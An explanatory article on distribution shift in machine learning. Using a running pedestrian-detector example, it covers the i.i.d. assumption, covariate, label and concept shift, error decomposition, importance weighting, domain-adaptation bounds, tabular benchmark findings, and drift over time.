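# Distribution shift: what the concept assumes about data and when it matters for deployed models

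## The standard picture: data as independent draws from one distribution

In machine learning, developers build computer programs, called models, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data used to train a model and that of the data it receives in use. Researchers often explain a model's failures by saying that the distribution changed. This explanation assumes that every example is a random draw from some probability distribution, an assumption that is older than machine learning and still in daily use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and image generators, lists distribution shift among nine central concerns and counts robustness to it as part of reliability.

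Suppose a car maker wants a program that takes a photograph from a camera behind the windscreen and determines whether there is a pedestrian on the road ahead. The company collects 60,000 photographs, and its staff mark each one "pedestrian" or "clear". The photograph is the input, x, and the mark is the label, y. Engineers shuffle the photographs and set aside 10,000 as a held-out test set; the other 50,000 are the training set. A training algorithm then adjusts the internal numbers of a classifier, f, until its answers match the training labels as closely as possible. Deployment is the period afterwards, when the classifier runs in customers' cars.

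A loss is a score for a single answer, and the simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. A loss can also penalise some mistakes more than others. A car maker, for example, would probably penalise a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. The average loss over the training photographs is the empirical risk, which training reduces, but it is a poor guide to later performance. As the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out, when no two inputs are alike, a program can make no mistakes on its training set by memorising it, and may then have to guess at every new case.

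What the company cares about is the average loss on photographs that nobody has taken yet. To give that phrase a meaning one needs some account of where photographs come from, and the standard account is short. There is a probability distribution P over pairs of photograph and label, the data-generating distribution. Every pair, whether in the pile or still to come, is a separate draw from P, and no draw affects another. Data of this kind are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The risk of the classifier is its expected loss under P:

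R(f; P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is a draw from P.

With mistakes as the loss, the risk is simply the true error rate. Nobody knows P, and the theory does not require anyone to.

### What the assumption buys

Fix the classifier, run it on the 10,000 held-out photographs, and write down 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. If the photographs are i.i.d. draws from P, these ones and zeros behave like tosses of one biased coin, and the coin's chance of coming up 1 is exactly R(f; P). The measured error is the share of ones. By the law of large numbers, that share approaches the underlying chance as the tosses accumulate. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the gap after any finite number n of them:

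Pr(|measured error − R(f; P)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if the classifier gets 4% of the held-out photographs wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of that, between roughly 2.6% and 5.4%. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes 40,000 photographs.

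The inequality holds for any distribution P, whatever the photographs show and however the classifier is designed. One condition is that the classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at its test results, and engineers can break this condition even if nothing changes in the world outside. If they finish twenty classifiers before testing any of them, the margin that covers all twenty at once grows only to about 1.8 points. But if they test one, adjust it based on its score and test it again on the same photographs, the later classifier depends on the test set and the calculation no longer applies. *Generalization in Classification* calls this adaptive overfitting, and adds that the theoretical worst cases may be too pessimistic a guide to practice.

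The independence assumption can fail just as easily. Suppose the 10,000 photographs are video frames from 100 drives, with 100 nearly identical frames from each. The company then has closer to 100 independent draws than 10,000, and the margin for 100 draws is almost 14 points.

The photographs taken in deployment may come from a different distribution, Q. The inequality still holds, because it concerns R(f; P), but the company wants to know R(f; Q), the error rate on photographs taken by the cars it has sold. The two error rates are equal only if Q equals P or differs from it in ways that don't change the error rate. The test set provides no evidence about this, because all of it came from P. Another million photographs from the same source would only narrow the interval for R(f; P), which may differ from R(f; Q).

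*Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a case very close to the running example. A company building a self-driving car needed a roadside detector. Real annotated images were expensive, so the company added synthetic ones from a video-game rendering engine. The detector did very well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to find that texture. The chapter gives no names or figures, so the story is only anecdotal evidence, but it illustrates the failure clearly. The company had a sound measurement of R(f; P), but Q lacked the cue that had made the task easy.

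### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift means that the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q differ. If Q may differ from P in any way, data from P support no conclusion about Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which the images and their proportions stay the same, but from one day to the next every "cat" is correctly called a dog and every "dog" a cat. A classifier that was always right would then always be wrong, and the unlabelled images could not reveal the change. Researchers therefore study restricted differences, in which one part of the distribution changes and another stays fixed.

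The usual restrictions come from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, the car maker might have taken most of its photographs on summer days, while its customers also drive on wet winter evenings. Dark photographs with glare then become common, but the correct label for any given photograph, pedestrian or no pedestrian, stays the same.

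In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs under each label, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, on the same streets during the school holidays, pedestrians might appear in 2% of photographs instead of 10%, while photographs with and without pedestrians look the same as before. This shift is harmless for clear photographs, but it can change the best answer for ambiguous ones. Suppose a photograph contains a blurred shape that is twelve times as common in photographs with a pedestrian as in those without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the photograph contains a pedestrian is 57% at the old frequency and 20% at the new one, so the best answer changes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian".

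In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. If the company decides to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the correct label for some photographs changes while their pixels stay the same. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on where one asks.

The names for these shifts vary across the literature. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, use "prior probability shift" for label shift and "concept drift" for concept shift. Deciding which of the three applies in a given case is harder, and the data do not always settle it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* offers a rule of thumb based on causation: covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input,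 as diseases cause symptoms. The car maker's data can reasonably be read either way. Pedestrians cause the pixels that depict them, which suggests label shift, but staff chose the labels after looking at the photographs, which suggests covariate shift. Real changes also tend to occur together. Selling the cars in another country would change the light, the number of pedestrians and perhaps the rules for who belongs on the road.

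### Why the framing dominates

This assumption is standard partly because it is mathematically convenient. If past and future examples are independent draws from one distribution, the law of large numbers applies, and an average over the past is evidence about the future. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that the framework is a mistake for data about people, but concede that it can look like the only one available for modelling the stable patterns that learning relies on.

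Everyday practice also builds in the assumption. When the engineers shuffled their 60,000 photographs and split them into two piles, they made the piles alike. If a third of the photographs came from one city, about a third of each pile did too. A random split produces test data that match the training data, however odd the whole collection may be. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project in which a classifier sorted microscope images of tissue into healthy and diseased. It did very well, even under cross-validation, which splits the data several times and tests on each part in turn, but it failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the two groups in separate batches, with light from the left for the healthy samples and from the right for the diseased ones, and the classifier had learned the direction of the light. Every random split of that dataset had the same flaw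 in both parts. According to the notes, cross-validation within one dataset cannot detect a shift; doing so requires comparing different datasets.

Data can also be split by time instead of at random. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls two projects from his time as a consultant in the 1970s. One was to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. Breiman randomly divided 30,000 compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and the resulting decision tree was 95% accurate. The other project was to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles. It used the first five years of records for training and the last two for testing, and it failed, with too many false alarms. The two problems were too different for the results to be evidence about the splits. Still, the ozone test checked whether a pattern from earlier years held in later ones,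 which a forecaster needs to know and a random split of the seven years would not have shown.

Benchmarks reward researchers for doing well on a random split. A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed test set on which researchers compare models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as relying on one trick: split the data, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a new algorithm is now judged largely by whether it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark. Colleagues therefore immediately recognise a half-point reduction in error under P as a result, whereas a researcher who shows that a model remains accurate under some Q must first persuade them that this Q was the right one to try.

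Breiman wrote that the theory of predictive algorithms makes only one assumption, that the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) suspect that he also assumed this distribution is the one about which somebody wants predictions. They argue that over the following two decades, researchers often relied on held-out tests without even that second assumption. They propose that the analyst state in advance which populations might supply the training data and which might be the target, and judge a method across all of them. They admit that the computation is often demanding, which partly explains why the simple split is still used.

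### From the average man to dataset shift

People treated populations as having a fixed statistical character well before computers. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer of the early nineteenth century, proposed applying techniques developed by Laplace and Gauss to the behaviour of people as well as the positions of stars, as The Nation (2023) recounts. In the 1830s, according to Cabinet (2004), he coined the term "average man" to support a new science of the whole population. The same offences recurred at much the same rate every year, and Quetelet explained this regularity by an abstract type, the average man of a nation, which stood to society roughly as a centre of gravity stands to a body. Höltgen and Williamson regard this as a forerunner of the data-generating distribution. In both cases, people observe a stable pattern and posit a hidden object that produces it. On their account,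 the modern version differs mainly in being finer-grained.

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, statisticians began to model populations as probability distributions, as they still do, and to ask what a scientist could learn about a population from a random draw (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Hardt and Recht also give an earlier example, which shows that such reasoning relies on a stable population. In 1693, Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths from Breslau, now Wrocław, to calculate the odds of dying at each age and, from those, the fair price of an annuity. Unlike London or Paris, Breslau was a fairly small town with a stable population and little migration.

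Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis brought the sampling picture into the theory of learning machines in a series of papers from 1964 onwards. The coin-tossing argument above applies to a classifier fixed before the test, so it does not cover error on the training set, which the algorithm uses to choose the classifier. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found conditions under which the measured and true error rates stay close for every classifier in a class at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. These conditions depend on the flexibility of the class, which they measured by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is three. The bound on the gap between the two error rates grows with this dimension and shrinks as the number of examples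 increases.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the result holds for any distribution, as long as it stays the same throughout. For modern neural networks, the result is too weak to be of much use. *Generalization in Classification* says that such guarantees might require trillions of examples, though thousands are often enough in practice. Practitioners therefore use a held-out test instead, which also assumes that the distribution stays the same.

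Even Breiman's 2001 article, which criticized statisticians who begin every analysis by assuming that a particular formula generated the data, kept the assumption of i.i.d. draws. It argued for methods that treat the mechanism as unknown and are judged by their predictions. In a comment published with the article, David Cox, one of the leading British statisticians of the time, distinguished predictions for situations directly similar to those behind the data from predictions under quite different conditions. For the similar kind, such as short-term economic forecasts or real-time flood warnings, Cox accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box might do better than an attempt to model the underlying process, as long as someone watched its stability and recalibrated it when necessary. But Cox noted that much prediction is of the other kind, such as predicting how the British epidemic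 of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease would develop, or how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used X-rays 10% less. In such cases, he argued, prediction without some understanding of the process becomes more and more tentative.

Cox's distinction depends on how far the available data bear on the question, which is a judgement about the subject matter as much as about frequencies. It therefore differs from the distinction between P = Q and P ≠ Q. The question about X-rays concerns the effect of an action that nobody has yet taken, so no sample from Q exists, and one cannot simply assume that P(y|x) will stay the same after it. A slightly rainier winter would also make Q differ from P, but the black box might still predict well.

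In the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observed that textbook methods assume identical distributions in training and testing, which is seldom true of systems "in the wild". Their example was a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam has changed. They defined dataset shift as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs in training and in testing, and covariate shift as the simpler case in which only the input distribution changes. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey distinguished several other kinds of shift. The philosopher David Corfield connected the subject to the old problem of when past experience justifies expectations about other times and places, and asked whether a probabilistic framework might be too narrow to hold the background knowledge such expectations need.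 Most of the volume stayed within that framework, assuming that training and deployment each have a distribution but not that the two are the same.

Anyone who says that the car maker's photographs have shifted from P to Q is therefore making several assumptions. The first is that P exists. The company has only a pile of photographs and a routine for taking them, and Höltgen and Williamson deny that such distributions exist, rejecting them even as an idealisation where the data concern people. The second is that P stayed the same while the company collected its data, though streets, cars and clothes were changing. The third is that photographs from motorways and school streets, and from new and scratched cameras, form a single population that one error rate can meaningfully summarise. An engineer who explains an accident by saying that the photograph lay outside the training distribution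 also needs a criterion for "outside", because almost every photograph a car takes differs in at least some pixels from every photograph in the training set.

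## How a changed distribution becomes a changed error rate

Suppose, for now, that P and Q both exist. A large difference between them may leave a model's error rate unchanged, while a small one may raise it sharply. To see why, we can use algebra to split the change in error into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different labels on the same inputs. Much of the theory of distribution shift consists of assumptions that remove one of these parts or limit its size.

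### Two sources of extra error

Keep the classifier f fixed. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs in training and deployment, which measure how common each input x is. Let r_P(x) be the error rate at x under P, meaning the probability that an input exactly like x has a label other than f(x). Let r_Q(x) be the same probability under Q. The risk is the average of these local error rates:

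R_P = ∫ p(x)·r_P(x) dx  and  R_Q = ∫ q(x)·r_Q(x) dx

Now consider a mixed quantity, ∫ q(x)·r_P(x) dx. It is the error rate the classifier would have if it met the inputs of deployment while the labels still behaved as they did in training. Subtracting R_P from R_Q, and then subtracting this quantity and adding it back, gives

R_Q − R_P = ∫ (q(x) − p(x))·r_P(x) dx + ∫ q(x)·(r_Q(x) − r_P(x)) dx

The first term multiplies the change in each input's frequency by the classifier's original error rate on that input. It is positive if inputs that were hard in training become more common in deployment, and negative if they become rarer. The second term multiplies the change in error rate on each input by how common that input is in deployment. The classifier gives the same answer for a given input in training and deployment, so its error rate on that input can change only if the labels do. The second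 term is therefore zero under covariate shift. The first term is zero if the relation between inputs and labels changes but the frequencies of the inputs don't. Label shift usually contributes to both terms. For example, a fall in the number of pedestrians changes the mix of photographs and also makes a blurred shape less likely to be a pedestrian.

Suppose the car maker's photographs differ only in whether they show day or night. The overall error rate then depends on three numbers:

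| Mix of day and night | Error by day | Error by night | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 50/50 | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| any mix | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 90/10 | 12% | 20% | 12.8% |
| 50/50 | 12% | 20% | 16% |

The classifier's error rate nearly triples from the first row to the second because it works at night more often, though it is no worse by day or by night. In the third row, it is equally accurate by day and by night, so changing the mix of the two doesn't affect its error rate. The fourth row has the original mix, but some daytime labels have changed meaning, perhaps because the company now counts people on scooters as pedestrians. An alarm that compares only the inputs would miss this change, but would go off in the third case if the mix changed, even though that change is harmless.

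In the last row both changes happen at once, and the error rate rises by 12.2 points. The identity attributes 7.2 of these points to the inputs and 5 to the labels. Changing the labels first and the mix second is equally correct, but it attributes 3.2 points to the inputs and 9 to the labels. The split therefore depends partly on a convention about the order of the changes, but the total does not.

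Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a compromise that many later studies use. They define a third input distribution, S, which is concentrated on inputs common in both training and deployment and has a density proportional to p·q/(p + q). They go from P to Q in three steps: change the inputs from P's to S's, change the labels while the inputs stay at S, and change the inputs from S's to Q's. For the car maker, S is about 79% day and 21% night, and the middle step accounts for 7.9 of the 12.2 points. The share of the damage due to the labels is therefore 41%, 74% or 65%, depending on the method. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions change little in practice with other reasonable definitions of S, but anyone who claims that one kind of shift causes most of a failure still needs to state the method.

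Splitting the change in error by cause is useful because each cause has a different remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, giving them more weight in the West Virginia data may help. If it has kinds of people that West Virginia lacks, somebody has to survey them. If people with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, the model needs new labels or new variables.

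### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift r_Q equals r_P, and the risk in deployment can be written as an average over the training distribution:

R_Q = ∫ q(x)·r_P(x) dx = ∫ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·r_P(x) dx

The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. If the mix of day and night photographs moves from 90/10 to 50/50, each night photograph gets a weight of 5 and each day photograph a weight of about 0.56. The weighted error on the old test set is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is the correct error rate for the new mix. The company can calculate this without labels from deployment if it knows the ratio, which it can estimate by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If an input drawn from an equal mixture of the two has probability π of being new, its weight is π/(1 − π).

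The same weights can be used in training. Shimodaira (2000) studied cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ in their characteristics from the whole population, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. When the statistical model is wrong, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio. For example, suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The best line for these inputs has a slope of 2, but the best line for deployment inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1. Weighting recovers the second line by giving the training points above 1 zero weight.

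If the true relation is a straight line, the same line is best everywhere and the weights are unnecessary. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), course notes from Columbia University, gives a short proof for any model fitted by maximum likelihood. The true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they also give the highest average, however often each input occurs. With limited data, weighting can make the fit worse in this case, because the fit then depends on fewer examples. A more flexible model class is more likely to contain something close to the true relation, which gives some reason to expect weighting to help it less.

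Weighting reduces the effective size of a sample. A common rule of thumb estimates that size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the weights above, the car maker's 10,000 test photographs have an effective size of about 3,600. If only 10 of them showed night, each would need a weight of 500, and the effective size would fall to about 40. If none did, the ratio would have a zero in its denominator, and there would be no night photographs to weight. Mohri's lecture slides on machine learning therefore list two conditions for such corrections: the support of Q must lie inside the support of P, and the labelling function must be the same in both. In the example of the curve, no weights would help a company that has data between 0 and 1 but deploys its model between 0 and 2. It has to trust that the formula it fitted still holds beyond 1.

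Weighting also cannot address the second condition. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes many uses of the method, but the method's statistical guarantees always depend on an assumption about how the two distributions differ.

### A bound on error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can conclude without assuming that the labelling rule stays the same. They considered a classifier h from some class H, such as all straight-line classifiers, with plenty of labelled data from training and only unlabelled inputs from deployment. Their main result, leaving out a term for finite samples, is

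R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the ordinary error rate in training conditions, which a held-out test measures.

The second concerns only the inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair in H, so differences between the distributions count only if classifiers in H can detect them. This allows d to be estimated from unlabelled samples if H has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. The better it does, the larger the divergence.

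The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) that any single classifier h* in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H has low error on both distributions, even one chosen with perfect knowledge of both.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. The classifier h can be wrong in deployment only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate there is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which they disagree. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate in training plus ½·d, by the definition of d. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

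The bound can be very loose. In the car maker's example, the mix goes from 90/10 to 50/50. A flexible class contains a pair of classifiers that disagree on every night photograph and no day photograph, so their disagreement rises from 10% to 50% and ½·d is 40 points. The bound then permits an error rate of 43.8% plus λ, while the true figure is 11%. The divergence doesn't depend on how well this particular classifier does at night, so it has to allow for one that fails completely there. For neural networks, the finite-sample term loosens the bound further. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a version of the bound to interpret their experiments in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, and they note that the dimension it depends on can be so large for neural networks that the bound guarantees nothing.

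The larger difficulty is λ, which includes an error rate under Q and so can't be measured without labels. In the textbook case of the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the divergence is zero, but the two error rates of every classifier add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound is true but uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the best joint classifier, and they write that an absolute one would need strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related.

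No theorem can remove the need for such assumptions. Whatever classifier an algorithm produces, its predictions on the deployment inputs would all be wrong under one possible Q and all be right under another. Both Qs fit the training data and the unlabelled inputs equally well, so confidence in the classifier has to come from knowledge of the streets and cameras.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of older data and a few labelled examples from deployment, with weight α on the deployment examples and 1 − α on the older data. The combined penalty from d and λ is proportional to 1 − α, so it shrinks as α grows. But putting all the weight on a handful of new examples makes the fit noisy, so the best α depends on how many new examples there are and how far apart the distributions are.

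### Which kind of change does more damage

Research on machine learning has concentrated on changes in the inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested whether that emphasis suits tabular data, in which each example is a row of recorded facts, as in a census or a hospital database. They took five datasets on income, health insurance, moving house, taxi trips and road accidents, and trained 22 kinds of model in one place or year for use in another. They then applied the three-step method of Cai and colleagues to the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Their collection of tests is called WhyShift. These are the seven cases they present in detail:

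| Task and change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
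| Income, ages altered artificially | 11.2 | 0% |

They also looked at 169 pairs of places or times between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of these pairs according to the main analysis (the introduction gives 80%), and for over 60% of the fall in 70.2% of them. The 60% threshold is more informative because concept shift's share can vary a lot with the method used to calculate it.

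Liu and colleagues chose these pairs for their large failures, and large failures may be more likely to involve a change in the labels. In five older benchmarks, they trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest (white men and then non-white women, for instance). These models did almost as well on the smallest group as the best models they could have trained on it. The last row of the table shows that covariate shift can also do harm. Liu and colleagues constructed that case by drawing 80% of the training data from younger Californians and 80% of the test data from older ones, and performance fell 11 points with no measurable change in the labels.

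The kind of shift also affects whether a model's accuracy on held-out training-side data predicts its accuracy on new data. In the artificial age example, differences in training-side accuracy explained 84% of the variance in accuracy on the new data across models. For road accidents in California and Oregon they explained 4%, so choosing the model with the best held-out score would have been close to choosing at random. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found a clear linear trend across 15 tabular tasks and 19 kinds of model, with a correlation of 0.81. Their result can differ from the accident result because it pools all the tasks, and a task that is easy in one place is usually easy in another. Liu and colleagues compared models on a single pair of places, as someone choosing a model would.

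Gardner and colleagues also found that the size of the drop in performance correlated with changes in label frequency. This is compatible with WhyShift's results, because label shift generally also changes the relationship between input and label. The-size of the drop depends heavily on which places are compared. In TableShift's income task, performance fell by only 1.25 points when the region changed, compared with 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico in WhyShift.

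Two later studies add to this evidence, but they share authors with WhyShift and so are not independent of it. Zeng and colleagues paired each of 51 areas of the United States with the 50 others for three prediction tasks from the census, which gave 7,650 moves from one area to another. They again found that concept shift accounted for most of the drop in performance. Each area appears in 100 pairs per task and all the data come from one survey, so the results are weaker evidence than 7,650 independent tests would be. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of WhyShift last revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust, by minimising the loss on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, did no better than ordinary ones.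 The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the distance.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much a few new labels help. They turned each census row into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into numbers, and trained a small network on the result. On the insurance task, adding 32 labelled people from the new state raised the average score by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, but by only 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. The language model is now old, but the pattern fits the bound, which suggests that labels from deployment help most when the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

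For images, the usual view is that covariate shift dominates. Liu and colleagues argue that people label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determines the label, and a photograph of a pedestrian shows a pedestrian in any country. But they didn't measure the two parts on image data. Their argument is good for clear photographs and settled categories, and weaker where annotators disagree or where the label records something outside the picture, such as whether a patient later fell ill.

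### Missing variables

Tables leave out more information than photographs do. *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*, a conference tutorial by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a one-bedroom flat, which rents for $3,075 on average in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. If the table records the number of bedrooms but not the city, the same row has a different correct rent in each place, even though the way rent depends on bedrooms and location hasn't changed.

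To see this in general, let u be a variable that affects the label but is missing from the data. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, u)·P(u|x), summed over the values of u

The relation the model can learn, P(y|x), is an average over the missing variable u. It changes whenever P(u|x) changes, even if P(y|x, u) is the same everywhere. Suppose that among graduates with office jobs, 80% earn more than $50,000 in high-wage towns and 30% do in low-wage towns. If 90% of these graduates in the training data live in high-wage towns, 75% of them earn more than $50,000. In a region where only 20% live in such towns, 40% do. A model that predicts a high income for all of them is wrong 25% of the time on the training data and 60% of the time in the new region. An analyst who sees only education and job would record a strong concept shift, while one who also had the town would record a covariate shift.

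The car maker's table had the same ambiguity. A rise in daytime error from 2% to 12% could mean that the labels had changed, or that the days had become foggier and the company had recorded only "day" or "night". Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables x includes.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that missing variables of this kind explain much of what researchers see on real data. They focus on hidden confounding, in which the missing variable u influences both the recorded inputs and the label. A change in how often each value of u occurs can then alter P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y) together, so that neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds. In a simulated example, y rises with x within every environment, but the environments with higher x have lower y for other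 reasons, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. Methods designed to find a relation common to all environments gave the same wrong slope. Adding summaries of each environment, such as its average x, corrected the direction, and adding a recorded variable informative about u improved the predictions further.

Models restricted to the causes of an outcome should in theory work well in new settings, yet a comparison on 16 tabular datasets found that models using every available variable did better, both in the original setting and in new ones. Missing causes would explain this result, which had puzzled researchers, because a variable that merely correlates with an unrecorded cause carries useful information. Reddy and colleagues support this explanation with proofs and with experiments on real and simulated data. It remains hard to test in any particular case, because nobody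 recorded the missing variable and because definitions and laws also change. For example, states have different rules for who may receive food stamps.

Adding a missing variable to the table helps when its values recur across places, as local wage levels do. For a rule that differs by state, one could add the state's name, which would make the relation between input and label stable by construction. But training data from California would have no rows marked "Puerto Rico", so the concept shift would just become a lack of support.

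### Measuring both shifts when the supports differ

The first term of the identity at the start of this section uses r_P(x) at inputs that occur in deployment. Where p(x) is zero, P does not determine how labels relate to inputs, so r_P(x) could take any value. The two terms still sum to R_Q − R_P, but the division between them is then arbitrary. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing labels only on inputs common to both distributions and putting the new inputs in a separate term.

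In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), revised as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), Chen and Xia match training inputs to deployment inputs to minimize the total distance between matched inputs. This procedure is called optimal transport, and they add a small adjustment that makes the matching unique. Their measure of covariate shift is the average distance between matched inputs, with that adjustment. Their measure of concept shift is the average difference between the labels of matched inputs. Both measures are defined even if the two distributions have no inputs in common. The deployment error is then at most the training error plus the two measures, each multiplied by a constant that limits how fast the loss can change as inputs or labels change.

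The estimated bound was tested on data from a public competition to predict how stable enzymes are at high temperatures. Thousands of participants had struggled to predict well for new enzyme families. A small network was trained on 60 families and tested on 120 others. For most families, the bound was just above the measured error, and a large concept shift between families appeared to cause the failure on new ones. On PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in several artistic styles, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error.

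The new definition can count covariate shift as concept shift. Suppose that y equals x everywhere, all training inputs are 0 and all deployment inputs are 1. The rule never changes, so in the standard vocabulary this is pure covariate shift. But the matching pairs 0 with 1, and because their labels differ, the measured concept shift is 1. So when the inputs lie far apart, the measure combines a change in the rule with the ordinary variation of labels from one input to another, and the "large concept shift" in the enzyme data may include some of each. The method also needs labelled examples from deployment. A company with enough of those can measure R_Q directly, so the method is mainly useful for explaining a failure that is already known.

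## The assumption of stationarity, and what monitoring of deployed models finds

When we compare a training distribution P with a deployment distribution Q, we treat both as fixed. But the car maker collects photographs over many months and its customers drive for years, so either distribution could change. Stationarity is the assumption that a distribution doesn't change over time. If the photographs are stationary, a run of 1,000 from March has the same distribution as a run of 1,000 from October.

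Exchangeability is a stronger assumption than stationarity. It means that every ordering of the same data is equally probable, so the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and exchangeable data are always stationary, but neither implication holds in reverse. For example, photographs of rain come in long runs because rain lasts for hours. If rainy spells are equally frequent and equally long all year, the sequence is stationary. It is not exchangeable, because one rainy photograph makes it likely that the next is rainy too, and shuffling would destroy that information. Now suppose that each camera has a fixed but unknown rate of blurred pictures. The order of one camera's blurred and sharp pictures carries no information, so they are exchangeable. But they are not independent to someone who doesn't know the rate, because each blurred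 picture is evidence that later ones will be blurred.

Drift is the usual name for distribution shift over time, and researchers commonly classify it as sudden, gradual or recurring. In images from a street camera, a software update that alters the colours overnight causes sudden drift, the slow spread of electric scooters causes gradual drift, and snow causes recurring drift. These labels depend on the time scale. An engineer who compares months would treat snow as drift, while one who compares years would treat it as ordinary variation. Similarly, a ten-year cycle looks like a gradual trend in three years of data.

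### The choice of time window

If data drift, someone has to decide which period "the" distribution describes. Höltgen and Williamson tested how much this choice matters when models predict income from US census data. For each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models, one on records from 2017 and the other on those same records plus records from 2014 to 2016, and compared their predictions for people in the 2018 data. Among carefully tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, though accuracy was almost the same. The disagreement was larger for models that drew finer distinctions between people, and larger again in smaller states.

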